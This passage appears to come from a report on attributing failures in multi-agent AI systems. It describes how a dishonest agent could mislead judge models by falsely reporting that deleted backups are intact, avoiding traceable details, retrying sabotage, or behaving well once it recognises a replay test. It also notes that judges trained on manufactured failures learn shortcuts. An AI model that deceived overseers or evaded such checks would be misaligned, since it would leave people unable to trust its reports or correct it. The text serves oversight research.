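A dishonest agent can also mislead the judging model. Luo and colleagues' method follows hand-offs and repeated details, so F1's false report would give it a convincing but incorrect trail. An agent that knew about the method could avoid repeating the details that link its work to the harm. Records from outside the harness, such as the backup server's log, would help.

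Replay is less reliable if the agent is pursuing a harmful goal. An honest agent that receives the right information will often continue correctly, but a saboteur whose first attempt was blocked may try again later. No single correction then saves the run, so the test seems to show that no step was at fault. The agent might also recognise the replay as a test and behave well. Canale and Soulis explicitly limit their study to honest mistakes.

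Training data is another difficulty, because developers have few confirmed cases of serious misconduct and are likely to manufacture examples. Judges trained on manufactured examples can be unreliable, as happened with Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers made 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases in which the outcome changed. Xu and Gao found that in one of its systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Judges trained on those examples reached 99.7% to 100% accuracy. When the researchers added reasoning after the error, these judges lost 31 to 99 points, while judges without that training lost at most 9 points.

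Replay could still help distinguish a mistake from a lie. An overseer could run F1 again several times with an unmistakable notice that the backup folder is missing. If F1 then reports the loss, it may have misread the original output. If it keeps writing that the backups are intact, misreading is a poor explanation, although F1 could still be following a bad instruction from P.
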